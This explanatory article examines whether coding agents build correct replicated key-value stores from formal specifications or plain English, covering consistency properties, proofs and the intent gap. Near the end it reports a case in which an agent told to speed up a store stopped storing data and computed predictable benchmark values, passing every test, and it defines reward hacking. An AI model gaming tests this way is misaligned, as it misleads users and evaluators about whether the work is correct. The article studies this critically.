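# Can AI coding agents write correct software from a formal specification alone, and does it beat a plain-language description?

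## Specifications, descriptions and the data store used to compare them

A coding agent is a language model that can write, compile, run and edit code over many steps. There are two main ways to tell it what a program should do. The usual way is a plain-language description, often a single paragraph of English. The other is a formal specification, which states the required behaviour in a mathematical language. A description is quick to write but easy to misread. A formal specification takes expertise and time to write, but its requirements are precise enough for a computer to check the program against them.

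Few studies have directly tested whether that extra work leads to better programs. In one that did, *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues gave the same agent either a formal specification or one English paragraph and asked it to write a replicated key-value store, a simple kind of database that keeps copies of its data on several machines.

### Specification, implementation and proof

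Formally verified software has three parts, and Agarwal and colleagues introduce them with a counter, which is about the smallest program that does anything. The specification names a type of state, a starting state called `init`, and two operations. `inc` takes a state and returns the next one, and `read` takes a state and returns a natural number. Two axioms follow, which any acceptable counter must make true:

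- read(init) = 0
- for every state s, read(inc(s)) = read(s) + 1

That is the whole specification. It leaves open how the counter stores its count, but it requires `read` to return n after `inc` is applied n times, starting from `init`.

The implementation is the code that runs. In this example the state is a list. `init` is the empty list, `inc` adds one element to the front, and `read` returns the length. A plain number would be more efficient, but both satisfy the axioms, so whoever writes the code can choose either.

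The proof shows that the implementation satisfies both axioms, in enough detail for a machine to check. It is short here, since the empty list has length 0 and adding an element to a list increases its length by one.

The words "for every state" matter most. Suppose a programmer kept the count in a 32-bit machine integer, which goes back to zero after 4,294,967,295. A test that increments the count a thousand times and checks that it reads 1,000 would pass, but the second axiom would be false at exactly one state, so no valid proof of it could exist.

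A proof checker is software that accepts a proof only if every step in it is valid. Agarwal and colleagues use Rocq (formerly Coq); other proof checkers include Lean, Dafny and Verus. When the checker accepts a finished proof, the theorem holds on every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone ran. Rocq also accepts files in which an author has left a step unproved by marking it `Admitted`, so a proof is finished only when no such steps or extra assumptions remain. If the checker rejects a proof, the program may still be correct, because the fault may be in the proof. The guarantee covers the program as written in Rocq. To run it on real machines, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, people also have to trust the translation into the programming language OCaml, the OCaml tools, the software that passes messages between machines, and the hardware.

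### What the coding agent does

A coding agent plans, writes code, compiles it, reads the error messages, runs tests and edits, and it can repeat this loop many times before returning a result. The comparison used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-5.4. In each session, Codex could compile, edit and test its code. Along with either the specification or the paragraph, it received an interface, a fixed list of function names and types that its program had to implement, but it did not have to write a proof.

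This loop is good at removing mistakes that show up as errors. It helps less when the agent misunderstands the request, because the agent will probably write tests that share the misunderstanding. The developer may not catch it either. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes developers who accept generated code with little or no review.

### Two meanings of "correct"

"Correct" can mean that a program does only what the written specification allows, or that it does what the person wanted. A proof checker checks only the first.

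Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and illustrates it with a request for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a reasonable reader could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A language model typically writes the first version. If the user wanted the second, the code runs and looks right but returns the wrong result. Two lines of formal specification make the second meaning explicit by requiring that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

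A formal specification can resolve an ambiguity, but it can also resolve it badly. Lahiri's second example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements two arrays have in common. It required the result to contain only elements found in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any two arrays, so a checker would pass a program that always returned an empty list. Changing one implication to run in both directions fixed this by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result. Automated testing of the specification exposed the flaw, but such testing needs examples of right answers, and ultimately only the user can say whether those are right.

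Agarwal and colleagues accept that their own method has the same limit, since a guarantee is only as strong as the specification behind it. They score every program against the formal specification, including programs from an agent that saw only the English description, so "correct" always has the first meaning in their comparison.

### The replicated key-value store

A key-value store has two operations. `put(k, v)` stores the value v under the key k, and `get(k)` returns the value stored under k. A replicated store keeps several copies of the data, called replicas, each on its own machine. The programs that read and write the data are its clients.

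People replicate data so that work can continue when a machine is down or a connection is poor. Terry, Demers and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto were thinking of mobile computers, which often lose their connection, when they wrote *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data* (1994). In the systems they describe, a client may read from and write to any server, and the servers pass updates to each other later.

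The drawback is that the copies differ for a while. A write reaches each replica as a message, and messages can arrive late or in different orders at different replicas. Grapevine, an early system of this kind, sent its updates by email, which could arrive out of order. In the formal model of Agarwal and colleagues, messages in transit form an unordered collection, so an old message can arrive after a newer one. A client waits for the answer to a `get` but continues after a `put` without waiting.

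Before a replica answers a read or applies a write, it checks a guard, which is a yes-or-no condition on its own state and any information the client attached to the request. If the condition does not hold, the replica does not accept the request yet. Much of the difficulty in designing a store comes from these guards and the bookkeeping they rely on.

The counter needs more bookkeeping when it is spread over several replicas and a client that increments and then reads must see its own increments. Instead of a single number, each replica has to store how many increments have arrived from each client. Each read request carries the number of increments that client has made. If the request carries a 3 and the replica has recorded only 2 from that client, an increment is still on its way and the replica must wait for it before answering.

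The specification grows too. For a data store, it is a small idealised store written in Rocq. This store can keep any amount of history and need not be fast. An implementation is correct if every sequence of reads and writes that clients can observe from it could also have come from the idealised store.

Even these specifications omit much of what an operator would want, so a store could pass every proof in the comparison and still be unfit for a data centre. Agarwal and colleagues list some of the omissions: adding or removing machines while the store is running, recovery from faults, and logging.

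### Four consistency properties

A store with no further rules could return any value a replica held. The comparison uses four properties that restrict this. Terry and colleagues defined three of them (read-your-writes, monotonic writes and monotonic reads) for a session, which is the series of reads and writes that one application performs. They also proposed a guarantee called "writes follow reads", which the comparison does not test on its own. In their design, the storage system either keeps a guarantee or reports to the application that it cannot, so a refusal is sometimes legitimate.

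Read-your-writes means that a client's reads reflect its own earlier writes. Grapevine lacked this property. Some users changed their password, typed the new one and got the reply "invalid password", because the login program had contacted a server that the change had not yet reached. Even with read-your-writes, a read may return a different value from the one the client wrote, since another client may have written to the same key in the meantime.

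Monotonic writes means that one client's writes take effect on every server in the order the client made them. If an author saves version N of a file and then version N+1, a server that receives the two in the opposite order and applies them as they arrive ends up with the older version.

Under monotonic reads, a client that has seen some state of the data never later sees an earlier one. Jepsen's *Monotonic Reads*, a reference page from a project that tests distributed databases, says that reads "cannot go backwards". Without this property, a new meeting in an online calendar can appear, vanish at the next refresh and then come back, because the calendar program is reading from different servers. The property applies to each client separately, so two colleagues may still see different calendars.

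Causal consistency requires every client to see an operation before any other operation it could have influenced. Clients may see unrelated operations in different orders. In the example from Jepsen's *Causal Consistency*, Attiya asks a group chat "shall we have lunch?", Barbarella answers yes and Cyrus answers no. Participants may see the two answers in either order, but nobody may see an answer before the question. The idea of "could have influenced" goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's happens-before relation. *Causal memory* (Ahamad, Neiger and Burns, 1995) formally defined a shared memory based on this relation, in which processes need to agree only on the order of causally related operations. This allows more concurrency than requiring a single order for all operations.

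Causal memory requires more than keeping a copy on every machine, broadcasting each write, and delivering causally related writes in order. The blog post *when is causal broadcast not enough for causal memory* (2024) gives a counterexample from a 1991 paper by Ahamad, Hutto and John. Process 1 writes 5 to a location x, and process 2 writes 2 to x before receiving that write. Neither write caused the other, so different machines may receive them in different orders. Process 2 applies its own 2, then receives the 5, and reads x as 5. Process 3 receives the 5 first and then the 2, so its copy holds 2. Process 3 then receives a message that process 2 sent after its read. Under causal memory, that read establishes that 5 replaced 2, so process 3 must also read 5, but the broadcast design returns 2.

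The post's writer, who teaches a graduate course on distributed systems, had found it counterintuitive that ordered delivery is not enough, and had not realized from reading the 1995 paper that a read operation alone could have this effect. A programmer working from an English sentence about cause and effect could easily miss it too.

### Why such a store is a hard test

All these properties concern the order of events, and a correct store has to satisfy them under every order that can occur. The number of orders grows very fast with the number of messages. Ten messages can reach one replica in 10!, or 3,628,800, different orders. If three replicas each receive the same ten messages, there are about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, not counting the timing of client reads. Agarwal and colleagues also count failures and concurrent updates among the events, and conclude that no realistic test suite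 can cover all the possibilities. The Grapevine password bug, for example, appeared only when the login program happened to reach a server that was behind, so a tester who tried again a minute later might have seen nothing wrong. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) points out that the machinery a system uses to detect and survive failures adds complexity, which can itself hide subtle bugs.

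Recent evidence suggests that many such bugs escape notice. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that builds formal models of existing concurrent and distributed systems and searches them for faults. Across 48 systems it found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. Model checking, a systematic search through the states a model can reach, exposed 200 of them. These totals are the tool's own count. The researchers had reported only 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 so far. Even 68 is a lot for software that developers were already maintaining.

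Key-value stores were also a practical choice for Agarwal and colleagues because the research literature already contained a formal specification of a causally consistent one, called Chapar. They wrote six more specifications with the help of an expert. They compared the formal specification with the English paragraph on four of those six: read-your-writes, monotonic writes, monotonic reads and a version of causal consistency.

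## The direct comparison and its results

Agarwal and colleagues ran the comparison as a side experiment, reported in an appendix, to see how well an ordinary coding agent does when it writes only the program. Their paper is mainly about their own system, which writes a program and its proof together. The experiment is big enough to show that Codex alone falls short, but very small for measuring how much a formal specification helps.

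For each of the four consistency properties, Codex wrote 100 candidate programs from the formal specification and another 100 from one paragraph of English. It then picked one program from each set of 100. Agarwal and colleagues judged only those eight programs and left the other 792 ungraded.

Each selected program had to pass two checks to count as correct. The first was an adversarial scenario, a fixed sequence of operations and message deliveries chosen to expose an incorrect program. The second was a refinement proof, a machine-checked proof that the program satisfies the specification.

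### What the two settings had in common

In both settings, Codex had to implement the same seven-function interface, with three functions on the client and four on the replica. For a read, the client's `getReq` builds the request and attaches the information the replica needs. On the replica, `getGuard` checks whether the request can be answered yet, and `get` looks up the value. When the response arrives, `getRes` updates the client's records. Writes use `putReq`, `putGuard` and `put`.

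Even in the paragraph-only setting, Codex had this interface, which reveals part of the design. It shows that reads and writes each have a guard, and that a client can keep records and send them with a request. People who describe a program to a coding agent in a paragraph don't normally supply such an interface, so this setting was probably easier than normal use.

Codex could compile and test its code, and it had to follow two rules in both settings. It could not write stubs, which are functions that do nothing or always return the same answer. It also had to keep the program's state bounded, so the program could not keep a record of every operation forever.

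### What differed

The comparison varied only the statement of the requirement, which was either a single plain-language paragraph or a formal definition in Rocq. The formal definitions run to 159 lines for read-your-writes, 158 for monotonic writes, 185 for monotonic reads and 248 for causal consistency.

The extra lines contain a design as well as a requirement. In the read-your-writes specification, each client numbers its writes and stores all of them. A read request carries the numbers of the client's earlier writes to that key. With each value, the replica stores its writer, the write's number, and the numbers of that client's earlier writes to the key. The guard compares the two sets of numbers. Agarwal and colleagues also give a leaner reference implementation, in which the client stores only the number of its latest write to each key and the replica checks for that one number.

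With the specification, Codex started from a complete but wasteful store and had to shrink it to meet the rule about bounded state. With the plain-language paragraph, it had to work out for itself what to number, what to send and what to compare.

This makes a win for the specification hard to interpret. It could come from the mathematical language, which leaves less room for misreading, or from the extra detail. Testing Codex with two pages of careful English describing the same bookkeeping would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include that setting or one where Codex got both the specification and the paragraph. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on combining the two. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, they tested language models on writing verified code from a collection of 12,504 formal specifications and found that adding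 plain-language descriptions did not significantly improve the results.

### The results

| Property | Specification: scenario | Specification: proof | Paragraph: scenario | Paragraph: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | Pass | Proved | Pass | Not proved |
| Monotonic writes | Pass | Not proved | Pass | Not proved |
| Monotonic reads | Fail | Not proved | Fail | Not proved |
| Causal consistency | Fail | Not proved | Fail | Not proved |

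The formal specification and the plain-language paragraph led to the same results on the adversarial scenario, with the same two passes and the same two failures. One of four proofs succeeded with the specification, and none did with the paragraph. The formal specification's only measured advantage is therefore the proof for read-your-writes.

Seven programs were not proved correct. Four of them had already failed the scenario, so they are wrong and no valid proof of their correctness can exist. The other three (the paragraph-only one for read-your-writes and both for monotonic writes) passed the scenario, and these two checks don't establish whether they are correct. Agarwal and colleagues describe the proof as catching the faulty programs that the scenario missed, but an unfinished proof doesn't show that a program is faulty.

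That leaves one program known to be correct, four known to be wrong and three undecided. The specification produced one or two correct programs, and the paragraph produced between zero and two. The result could therefore be anything from 2–0 in favor of the specification to 2–1 in favor of the paragraph.

The four failures are the most reliable result here. For monotonic reads and causal consistency, Codex had the exact requirement and a hundred attempts, and it could test its own work, yet the program it chose still failed on a single prepared scenario. The other 99 may have included a correct program, but a user would have received the one Codex chose.

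### Why the programs failed

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures to textbook patterns such as last-write-wins. In a last-write-wins store, every write carries a timestamp, and a replica that receives two values for the same key keeps the one with the later timestamp. This is a common way to get replicas to agree eventually, and a language model's training data will have included it many times.

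The pattern determines which of two values a replica should keep when it has received both, but monotonic reads depends on whether the replica has received what the client already saw. In the online calendar, a replica that has not received the new meeting has nothing to compare, so without a suitable guard it returns the old version. Causal consistency has the same problem across keys. If a question is stored under one key and its answer under another, comparing timestamps within each key does not stop a replica from showing the answer before the question arrives.

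Last-write-wins does better on the saved-file example for monotonic writes. If version N arrives after version N+1, the replica discards N and keeps the newer file. This is consistent with both settings passing the scenario for this property, although we can't tell from this which design the selected programs used.

If this explanation is right, it also helps explain why the specification helped so little. The specification gave Codex an explicit guard for each property, but Codex still produced stores that allowed the wrong reads. It may have recognised a familiar kind of task and written the familiar solution. Naming the pattern in the prompt and forbidding it could test this.

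### How much weight one proof can bear

A correct program can lack a proof only because whoever was looking for one gave up. In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seven programs that their own system had already proved correct, and asked it for the proofs. It proved four of the seven. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of agents that write programs and prove them correct, shows that proofs also lag behind programs on smaller tasks. The share of problems with a test-passing program rises quickly towards 100%, while the share with a finished proof rises much more slowly.

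However, the three proofs Claude Code missed were all for versions of causal consistency, the hardest properties. It did prove the programs for read-your-writes and monotonic writes, so a missing proof for one of these simpler properties is a bit more suspicious than the overall figure of four in seven suggests. The paragraph-only program for read-your-writes may well have a real fault, although none has been shown.

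Luck is a bigger worry, because each cell in the table rests on one selected program, with no repeats. Elsewhere Agarwal and colleagues ran everything three times, and the results often differed between runs. When they asked Codex to write the program and the proof itself, it succeeded in all three runs on read-your-writes and in two on monotonic writes. When they made their own system finalize a program before starting the proof, it succeeded in two runs on read-your-writes and in one on monotonic writes.

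Chance could clearly produce a split like the one in the table. If both settings had produced equally good programs, each with the two-in-three chance of ending up with a proof seen for read-your-writes, exactly one program would get a proof in 4/9 of pairs, or about 44%. Half of those splits would favour the specification. The exact percentage means little, because the two-in-three rate comes from only three runs of a different system.

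The ranking of the four properties seems better supported than the ranking of the two settings. When Codex also had to write the proof, it failed all three attempts at monotonic reads and all three at causal consistency. These are the same two properties where it failed the scenario in both settings here.

Only the chosen program was graded, so any benefit from the specification could have come from Codex writing better programs or from it recognising a good one among the hundred. The results also don't show whether a typical candidate from the specification was better than a typical candidate from the paragraph, which is arguably what most people would want to know. Grading all 800 candidates on the scenario would have given a far more informative comparison than grading eight.

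### Marking English against a formal answer key

Codex never saw the formal definition used to grade the programs it wrote from the paragraph alone. This is only partly unfair, because the proof has to show only that a program does nothing the specification forbids, so a program that is stricter than necessary can still pass. Codex is at a disadvantage when the English permits something that the formal definition forbids, or when the paragraph leads to a design that is correct but awkward to prove.

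English and formal versions of a requirement can easily differ, as they do in Agarwal and colleagues' account of read-your-writes. The English version requires the replica to have applied every write the client has issued. The printed formula requires less. Under the formula, the replica compares its records with the client's only if the value it currently holds for the key being read came from that client. If the value came from another client, the replica answers immediately.

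Suppose an administrator sets a user's password, the user changes it, and the user then reads it from a replica that has not received the change. The replica holds a value written by the administrator, so the formula lets it return the old password. The English sentence and the original 1994 definition of read-your-writes would not. A program that followed the English strictly would still satisfy the formula, so this gap need not have put the paragraph-only setting at a disadvantage. But going by the printed definition, the one Codex program that was proved correct has a weaker guarantee than the English sentence the formula is supposed to capture.

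### Newer models

All of these results come from GPT-5.4, which is no longer a leading model. *AuXSpec* (November 2026), a paper on generating specifications, includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among its frontier models. Agarwal and colleagues revised their paper on 1 December 2026 and still report this comparison only for GPT-5.4. No one appears to have published a rerun with a newer model.

The choice of model and its reasoning setting can matter a lot in this kind of work. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that, on the same 100 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 52 with verified Dafny code and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77. GPT-5.5 solved 75 on its low reasoning setting and 86 on medium. In the data-store comparison, a stronger model might close the gap by guessing the right guards from the plain-language paragraph, or widen it by making better use of the specification.

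The nearest later test uses a different kind of task. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix 500 real issues from existing Python projects. In some runs they also gave it a correct specification, either in one of three formal languages or in EARS, a structured format for natural-language requirements. The EARS runs are close to the missing setting with careful English.

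Without any specification, 85.0% of the fixes passed the projects' hidden tests. With a formal specification, between 94.0% and 96.2% passed, depending on the language, and with structured English, 97.8% passed. As with the data stores, ordinary testing showed no advantage for the formal specification over structured English.

The difference appeared under a stricter check. For the formal versions, Ma and colleagues required a verified implementation that matched the submitted fix, and 93.6% to 95.0% of the issues still passed. For the English version, language-model auditors looked for inputs where the submitted fix behaved differently from the known correct fix, and the pass rate dropped to 80.0%. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing tests and being correct.

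That conclusion seems too strong, because the two groups were tested differently. A program can fail a search for any difference from a reference fix because of behaviour that a formal specification leaves open. The agent working from a formal specification also had a verifier, while the agent in the audited English runs did not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the specification from the effect of the verifier. Structured English did improve the audit results, with 80.0% of issues passing when the agent had an English specification and 58.2% passing the same kind of audit when it had no specification.

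## What the plain-language paragraphs leave undecided

In the paragraph-only setting, Codex had very little English to work from. Agarwal and colleagues print the four paragraphs, and none is longer than two sentences. For monotonic writes, monotonic reads and read-your-writes, the formal requirement comes down to a single guard, so the English and the formula are easy to compare. (Causal consistency combines several conditions.)

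The comparison shows what Codex had to guess. It also shows that the English is sometimes closer to what a user would want than the formula is.

### Reading the formulas

Each guard compares what a client has done or seen with what a replica has on record. Clients number their writes 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a client's name and a number together identify one write. The formulas use these symbols:

- c is the client making the request, and k is the key it wants to read or write.
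- p is a set of numbers that the client sends with the request, identifying its own earlier writes to k.
- d is the set of writes that the client has already read under k, each listed with its writer.
- A prime mark means that the item comes from the replica's record for k. Client c′ wrote the value that the replica now holds, t′ is the number of that write, and p′ and d′ list other writes on record.
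- ⊆ means "is contained in", ∪ joins two sets, and ⇒ means "if … then".
- A bar narrows a set, so p′|c is the part of p′ that belongs to client c.

In the examples below, Ana and Ben write to the store and Cara reads from it.

### Monotonic writes: may a replica skip one?

The paragraph for monotonic writes is a single sentence, which requires a client's writes to be "applied at every replica in the order the client issued them". The replica checks this guard before it applies a write:

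p ⊆ p′|c

Here p′ is the replica's record of all the writes it has applied to the key. The replica applies a client's new write only if it has already applied all of that client's earlier writes to the same key.

Suppose Ana saves "draft" under a key as write 1 and then "final" as write 2, and write 2 reaches a replica first. Write 2 carries p = {1}. The replica has applied nothing from Ana, so p′|c is empty, the guard fails and "final" has to wait. Write 1 then arrives with an empty p, so it passes. Once the replica has applied write 1, "final" passes too.

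A last-write-wins store would also finish with "final", but it would apply "final" at once and discard the late "draft", as in the saved-file example. A programmer could defend either of two readings of the English. This store breaks the rule if every write must take effect at every replica, but follows it if the rule is only that an older write must never replace a newer one.

For this kind of store, the choice hardly matters to users. A client who reads "final" can't tell whether the replica skipped "draft" or applied it a moment earlier. Agarwal and colleagues define correctness by what clients can observe, so skipping should count as correct. But a program fails their adversarial scenario if it accepts any operation that the specification rejects. If the scenario includes a second write that arrives early, a last-write-wins store would fail even though its reading of the English is harmless.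 Skipping would produce wrong values in a store where a write meant "add 10" instead of "set to 10".

The English sentence also orders all of a client's writes, whereas the guard orders only writes to the same key. Suppose Ana uploads a photo under one key and then adds it to an album under another. If the album write arrives first, the replica applies it at once, because Ana has never written to the album before and so its p is empty. The guard therefore allows Cara to open the album and find an entry for a photo that isn't there, which the English, read literally, forbids.

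If an agent followed the English here, its code would be just as correct, but the replicas would hold back more writes, and the bookkeeping would probably make the proof longer.

### Monotonic reads: older than what?

The English for monotonic reads has two halves. In the first, a client's successive reads "observe non-decreasing replica states". The second half puts it in terms of values: "once a client has seen a value, later reads must not appear older". The guard is:

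d|c′ ⊆ d′|k ∪ {t′}

The left side contains the writes to this key that the client has read from the writer whose value the replica now holds. The right side contains the numbers of that value and of the same writer's earlier writes to the key. So the replica may answer if its value is at least as new as anything the client has read from that writer under this key.

Suppose Ana's write 1 sets a meeting to "10:00" and her write 2 changes it to "11:00". Cara reads "11:00" from one replica. If she then tries to read from a replica that still holds "10:00", the guard compares {2} with {1} and fails, so the replica can't give her the old time. Every reading of the English gives the same result.

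Now suppose Ben has set the same meeting to "noon", and Cara's second replica holds his value. She hasn't read any of Ben's writes, so the left side is empty. An empty set is contained in every set, so the check passes and the replica returns "noon". Cara then goes back to the first replica, which hasn't received Ben's write, and reads "11:00" again, and that read also passes.

Cara has now seen 11:00, then noon, then 11:00 again. One of those two steps took her from a newer write to an older one, whichever write is newer. Someone who took "older" to mean earlier on a single timeline would reject that sequence, but the guard allows it because it never compares writes by different people.

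The phrase about replica states suggests another test, because the natural way to order two states is by the writes they contain, with the later state containing everything in the earlier one. By that test, a replica that had missed Ana's second write could not answer Cara, even with Ben's value. One sentence of English therefore supports at least three rules, based on a shared clock, on the set of writes received, or on each writer's own numbering, which is the rule the specification uses.

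The wording about states may also lead an agent to a faulty design. Agarwal and colleagues name "vector-clock dominance", along with last-write-wins, as a textbook pattern that Codex chose. A vector clock is a list of counters, one for each writer. In a simple version, a replica records the highest write number it has received from each writer, on any key, and answers a read if none of its counters is behind the client's.

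Suppose Ana's write 3 goes to a different key, and a replica has received her writes 1 and 3 but not 2. Its counter for Ana is 3. Cara has seen write 2, so the replica appears to be ahead of her and returns "10:00". The formal guard prevents this because it checks the key itself. Counters can work if replicas also hold back writes that arrive early, as one of the expert's reference stores for causal consistency does. The published results don't show whether Codex's programs made this mistake. The wording can't be the whole explanation, since Codex also failed on monotonic reads when it had the formal specification.

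The printed guard also has a gap. Every key starts with an initial value, which the specification attributes to a placeholder writer with write number 0. Suppose Cara has read "11:00" and then reads from a replica that has received no writes. The replica still holds the placeholder's value, and Cara has read nothing newer from the placeholder, so the guard passes and she gets the blank starting value. The meeting disappears from her calendar, which monotonic reads is supposed to prevent.

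### Read-your-writes: where the English is stricter

For read-your-writes, the English requires that a read "must return the client's value or a more recent one". The guard is:

c = c′ ⇒ p ⊆ p′ ∪ {t′}

If the client asking also wrote the value the replica holds, that value must be the client's latest write to the key, and all the client's other writes to the key must be on the list of writes before it.

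This works as intended when Ana is the only writer. After she writes to a key twice, her read request carries {1, 2}. A replica that holds only write 1 fails the guard. A replica that holds write 2 passes even if it never received write 1, because write 2's list includes write 1.

"More recent" becomes unclear once Ben writes to the same key. Suppose Ana's computer stamps her write 10:00:02 and Ben's computer, whose clock is slightly slow, stamps his 10:00:01, but Ben's write reaches the replica last. Ana's value is more recent by timestamp and Ben's by arrival, and the English description doesn't specify which order to use. The formula doesn't restrict values that somebody else wrote, so it doesn't need to choose.

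That goes much further than settling close calls. It covers any value Ben wrote, even one from last week, which is how the administrator's old password was returned in the earlier example. It seems to cover the initial value too. If Ana writes to a key for the first time and immediately reads it from a replica that has received nothing, she gets the blank. The condition after the arrow doesn't apply, because the placeholder wrote that value, not Ana. A client could therefore fail to see its own write even with no second person involved.

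A misprint is possible but seems unlikely. The comment beside the formula reads "If stored value is from requesting client, his puts not missed", which matches the symbols. The same "if" appears in the reference implementation, in the store that combines read-your-writes with monotonic writes, and in the causal consistency specification. But the accompanying prose requires the replica to have "applied every put in that set", without this exception. The Rocq files that Codex received could also be stricter than the printed figures.

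The exception may come from how the specification stores data. When Ben's write replaces Ana's, the replica's record for that key keeps only Ben's numbers, leaving nothing to compare with Ana's. The monotonic-writes specification does keep a record for each client. With the same record here, the guard could be p ⊆ p′|c, so that a replica could answer Ana only after applying all her writes to the key, which would match the English description.

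Neither version guarantees that Ana will get an answer. In the printed specification, a replica accepts every write and keeps whichever arrived last. If Ana's write 2 arrives before her write 1, the replica ends up holding write 1, and her reads of that key fail the guard until a new write replaces it. A last-write-wins store would have kept write 2 and answered her. The formula only limits which replies are allowed, but an agent could reasonably take "must return" to mean that the store has to reply.

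A formal specification can miss what people want just as an English one can, and the mistake may be harder to see. Anyone who uses a database can spot a mistake in a sentence about reading back what they wrote, but to spot one in c = c′ ⇒ p ⊆ p′ ∪ {t′}, a reader has to decode the symbols and then think of the case where c and c′ differ. Agarwal and colleagues wrote these specifications with an expert in both formal verification and distributed systems, so lack of skill is not a good explanation for the mistake.

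### Asking about the cases that differ

Writing out a short sequence of events and asking what the store should do is a better way to find these gaps than rereading the English. A coding agent could ask the same kind of question before it settles on a design. Without an answer it has to guess, and Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes such guesses as sometimes brilliant and sometimes completely wrong.

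Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder, in which a language model writes several candidate programs from one prompt, along with some tests. TiCoder gives priority to tests on which the programs produce different outputs, and it asks the user to mark each test "yes", "no" or "undefined". It then discards the programs that conflict with the answers.

In one example, the prompt asks for the shared elements of two lists. The user approves a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], then rejects one in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. TiCoder can now drop every candidate that keeps repeats, without the user having to state a rule about them.

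In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported a lower mental load, and most preferred working with TiCoder. The effects are large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. The percentages measure how well the developers judged code, so they don't directly show how much better the final programs were. The tasks also suited the method, since anyone can look at two short lists and decide what the answer should be.

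The same approach could work for the data stores. Codex wrote 100 candidates for each property, and any sequence of messages that they handle differently could be turned into a question for the user. If Ana's second write arrives before her first, may the replica show it? If Cara has read Ana's value, may she then get Ben's? A user could answer these without knowing any set notation. "Undefined" would be a sensible answer to the question about skipped writes, since most people wouldn't care. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar approach as future work, in which an agent questions a person in ordinary language until it arrives at a formal specification.

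But a tool that asks the user about differences between candidate programs has nothing to ask when they all behave the same way. If all 100 programs used last-write-wins and returned the stale meeting time, no test would distinguish them, and the user would have to raise the problem unprompted.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Some requirements go unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. *The Verification Bottleneck in AI-Generated Software* (2026) describes a password-reset feature that a coding agent built on request in about five minutes, complete with emails and a user interface. The reset link worked more than once, so anyone who later got hold of an old email could have used it to change the password again. The request hadn't said that a link should work only once, and the feature worked correctly on every path a person would normally click through.

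In a follow-up, *The Contract Discovery Bottleneck* (2026), the same writer added a separate specification of the feature's behaviour. A verifier rejected the reusable link, the agent fixed it, and the new version passed. This shows that an agent can act on a requirement once it is explicit. It's weaker evidence that writing a specification would have revealed the requirement, because the writer already knew what was missing.

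*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent was asked to make another key-value store faster. The agent's version no longer stored the data, which let it handle six times as many operations per second, and it still passed every correctness test.

The agent's program didn't store the values anywhere, whereas the familiar shortcut is to keep them in memory and skip the slow step of saving them to disk, which risks losing recent writes in a crash. The benchmark generated its test values by a predictable pattern, so when the benchmark requested one, the program calculated it from the pattern and returned it. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, gives the same account from a conference talk by Ion Stoica, who co-wrote the paper.

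The task's requirements never included the rule that a store must keep the values its clients supply. Krentsel and colleagues point out that few people would think to write that down, and say that they didn't either.

They distinguish two faults in the set-up. One is a "requirement gap", where the written requirements fall short of what people want. Here, the requirements didn't say that the program must store arbitrary values. The other is a "model gap", where the test conditions don't match real use. Here, the test values were predictable, unlike real ones. Fixing one fault doesn't fix the other. Random test values would have exposed this program, but the written requirements would still have been incomplete. Adding the missing sentence would have made the program plainly wrong, but it would still have passed the old benchmark.

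A formal specification of the kind used for the four consistency properties would have included the missing sentence automatically, because each such specification describes a small store in which `put` records a value v and `get` returns it, whatever v is. A program that invents its values could not satisfy this for every v, so no valid proof of it could exist. The English paragraphs give much less protection against such a program. The one for monotonic writes doesn't mention reading at all, which leaves only the rule against stubs and the agent's general knowledge of databases to prevent invented values.

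That advantage is limited because the formal specifications contain only what was needed to make the small store work. They don't cover recovery from faults, so a store that lost everything in a power cut could satisfy them. Krentsel and colleagues give almost the same example of an omission, a request to "put and get values" that doesn't mention keeping them after a crash.

Besides omission, they list three other sources of the requirement gap:

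- Ambiguity: the networking and billing teams may understand "prioritize VIP traffic" differently.
- Conflict: a strict limit on response time may be incompatible with encrypting every request, and nobody has decided which comes first.
- Change: a requirement that was right last year may no longer match the product or the law.

Writing the description in a precise language removes ambiguities, such as the questions about skipped writes and "older" values, but it fixes omissions only if the writer happens to notice them while writing.

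Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap is closed, partly because people can judge a specific behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind it. TiCoder's yes-or-no tests are a good format for the same reason. People also learn what they want by using the system. Someone may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out a four-figure one. Writing the original paragraph more carefully, or in a formal language, would not have produced that requirement.

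### Misreading and exploitation

The reset link and the fake data store both passed their tests because a requirement was left unwritten, but they are different kinds of failure. Making the link reusable didn't improve the agent's score and was an ordinary way to fill in an incomplete request. The fake store scored better because it broke the unwritten requirement. The benchmark measured speed, and computing a value was faster than storing it.

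Krentsel and colleagues say, roughly, that reward hacking occurs when improving a program against a fixed test selects a version because behaviour that people would reject raises its score. A gap in the requirements or the test conditions allows this, and the agent's intent doesn't matter. Their example is locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. If an agent removes the locks to gain speed, and the test workload never triggers the bug this causes, that is reward hacking. A timing bug that the tests happen to miss is an ordinary mistake, even though the faulty code could be identical.

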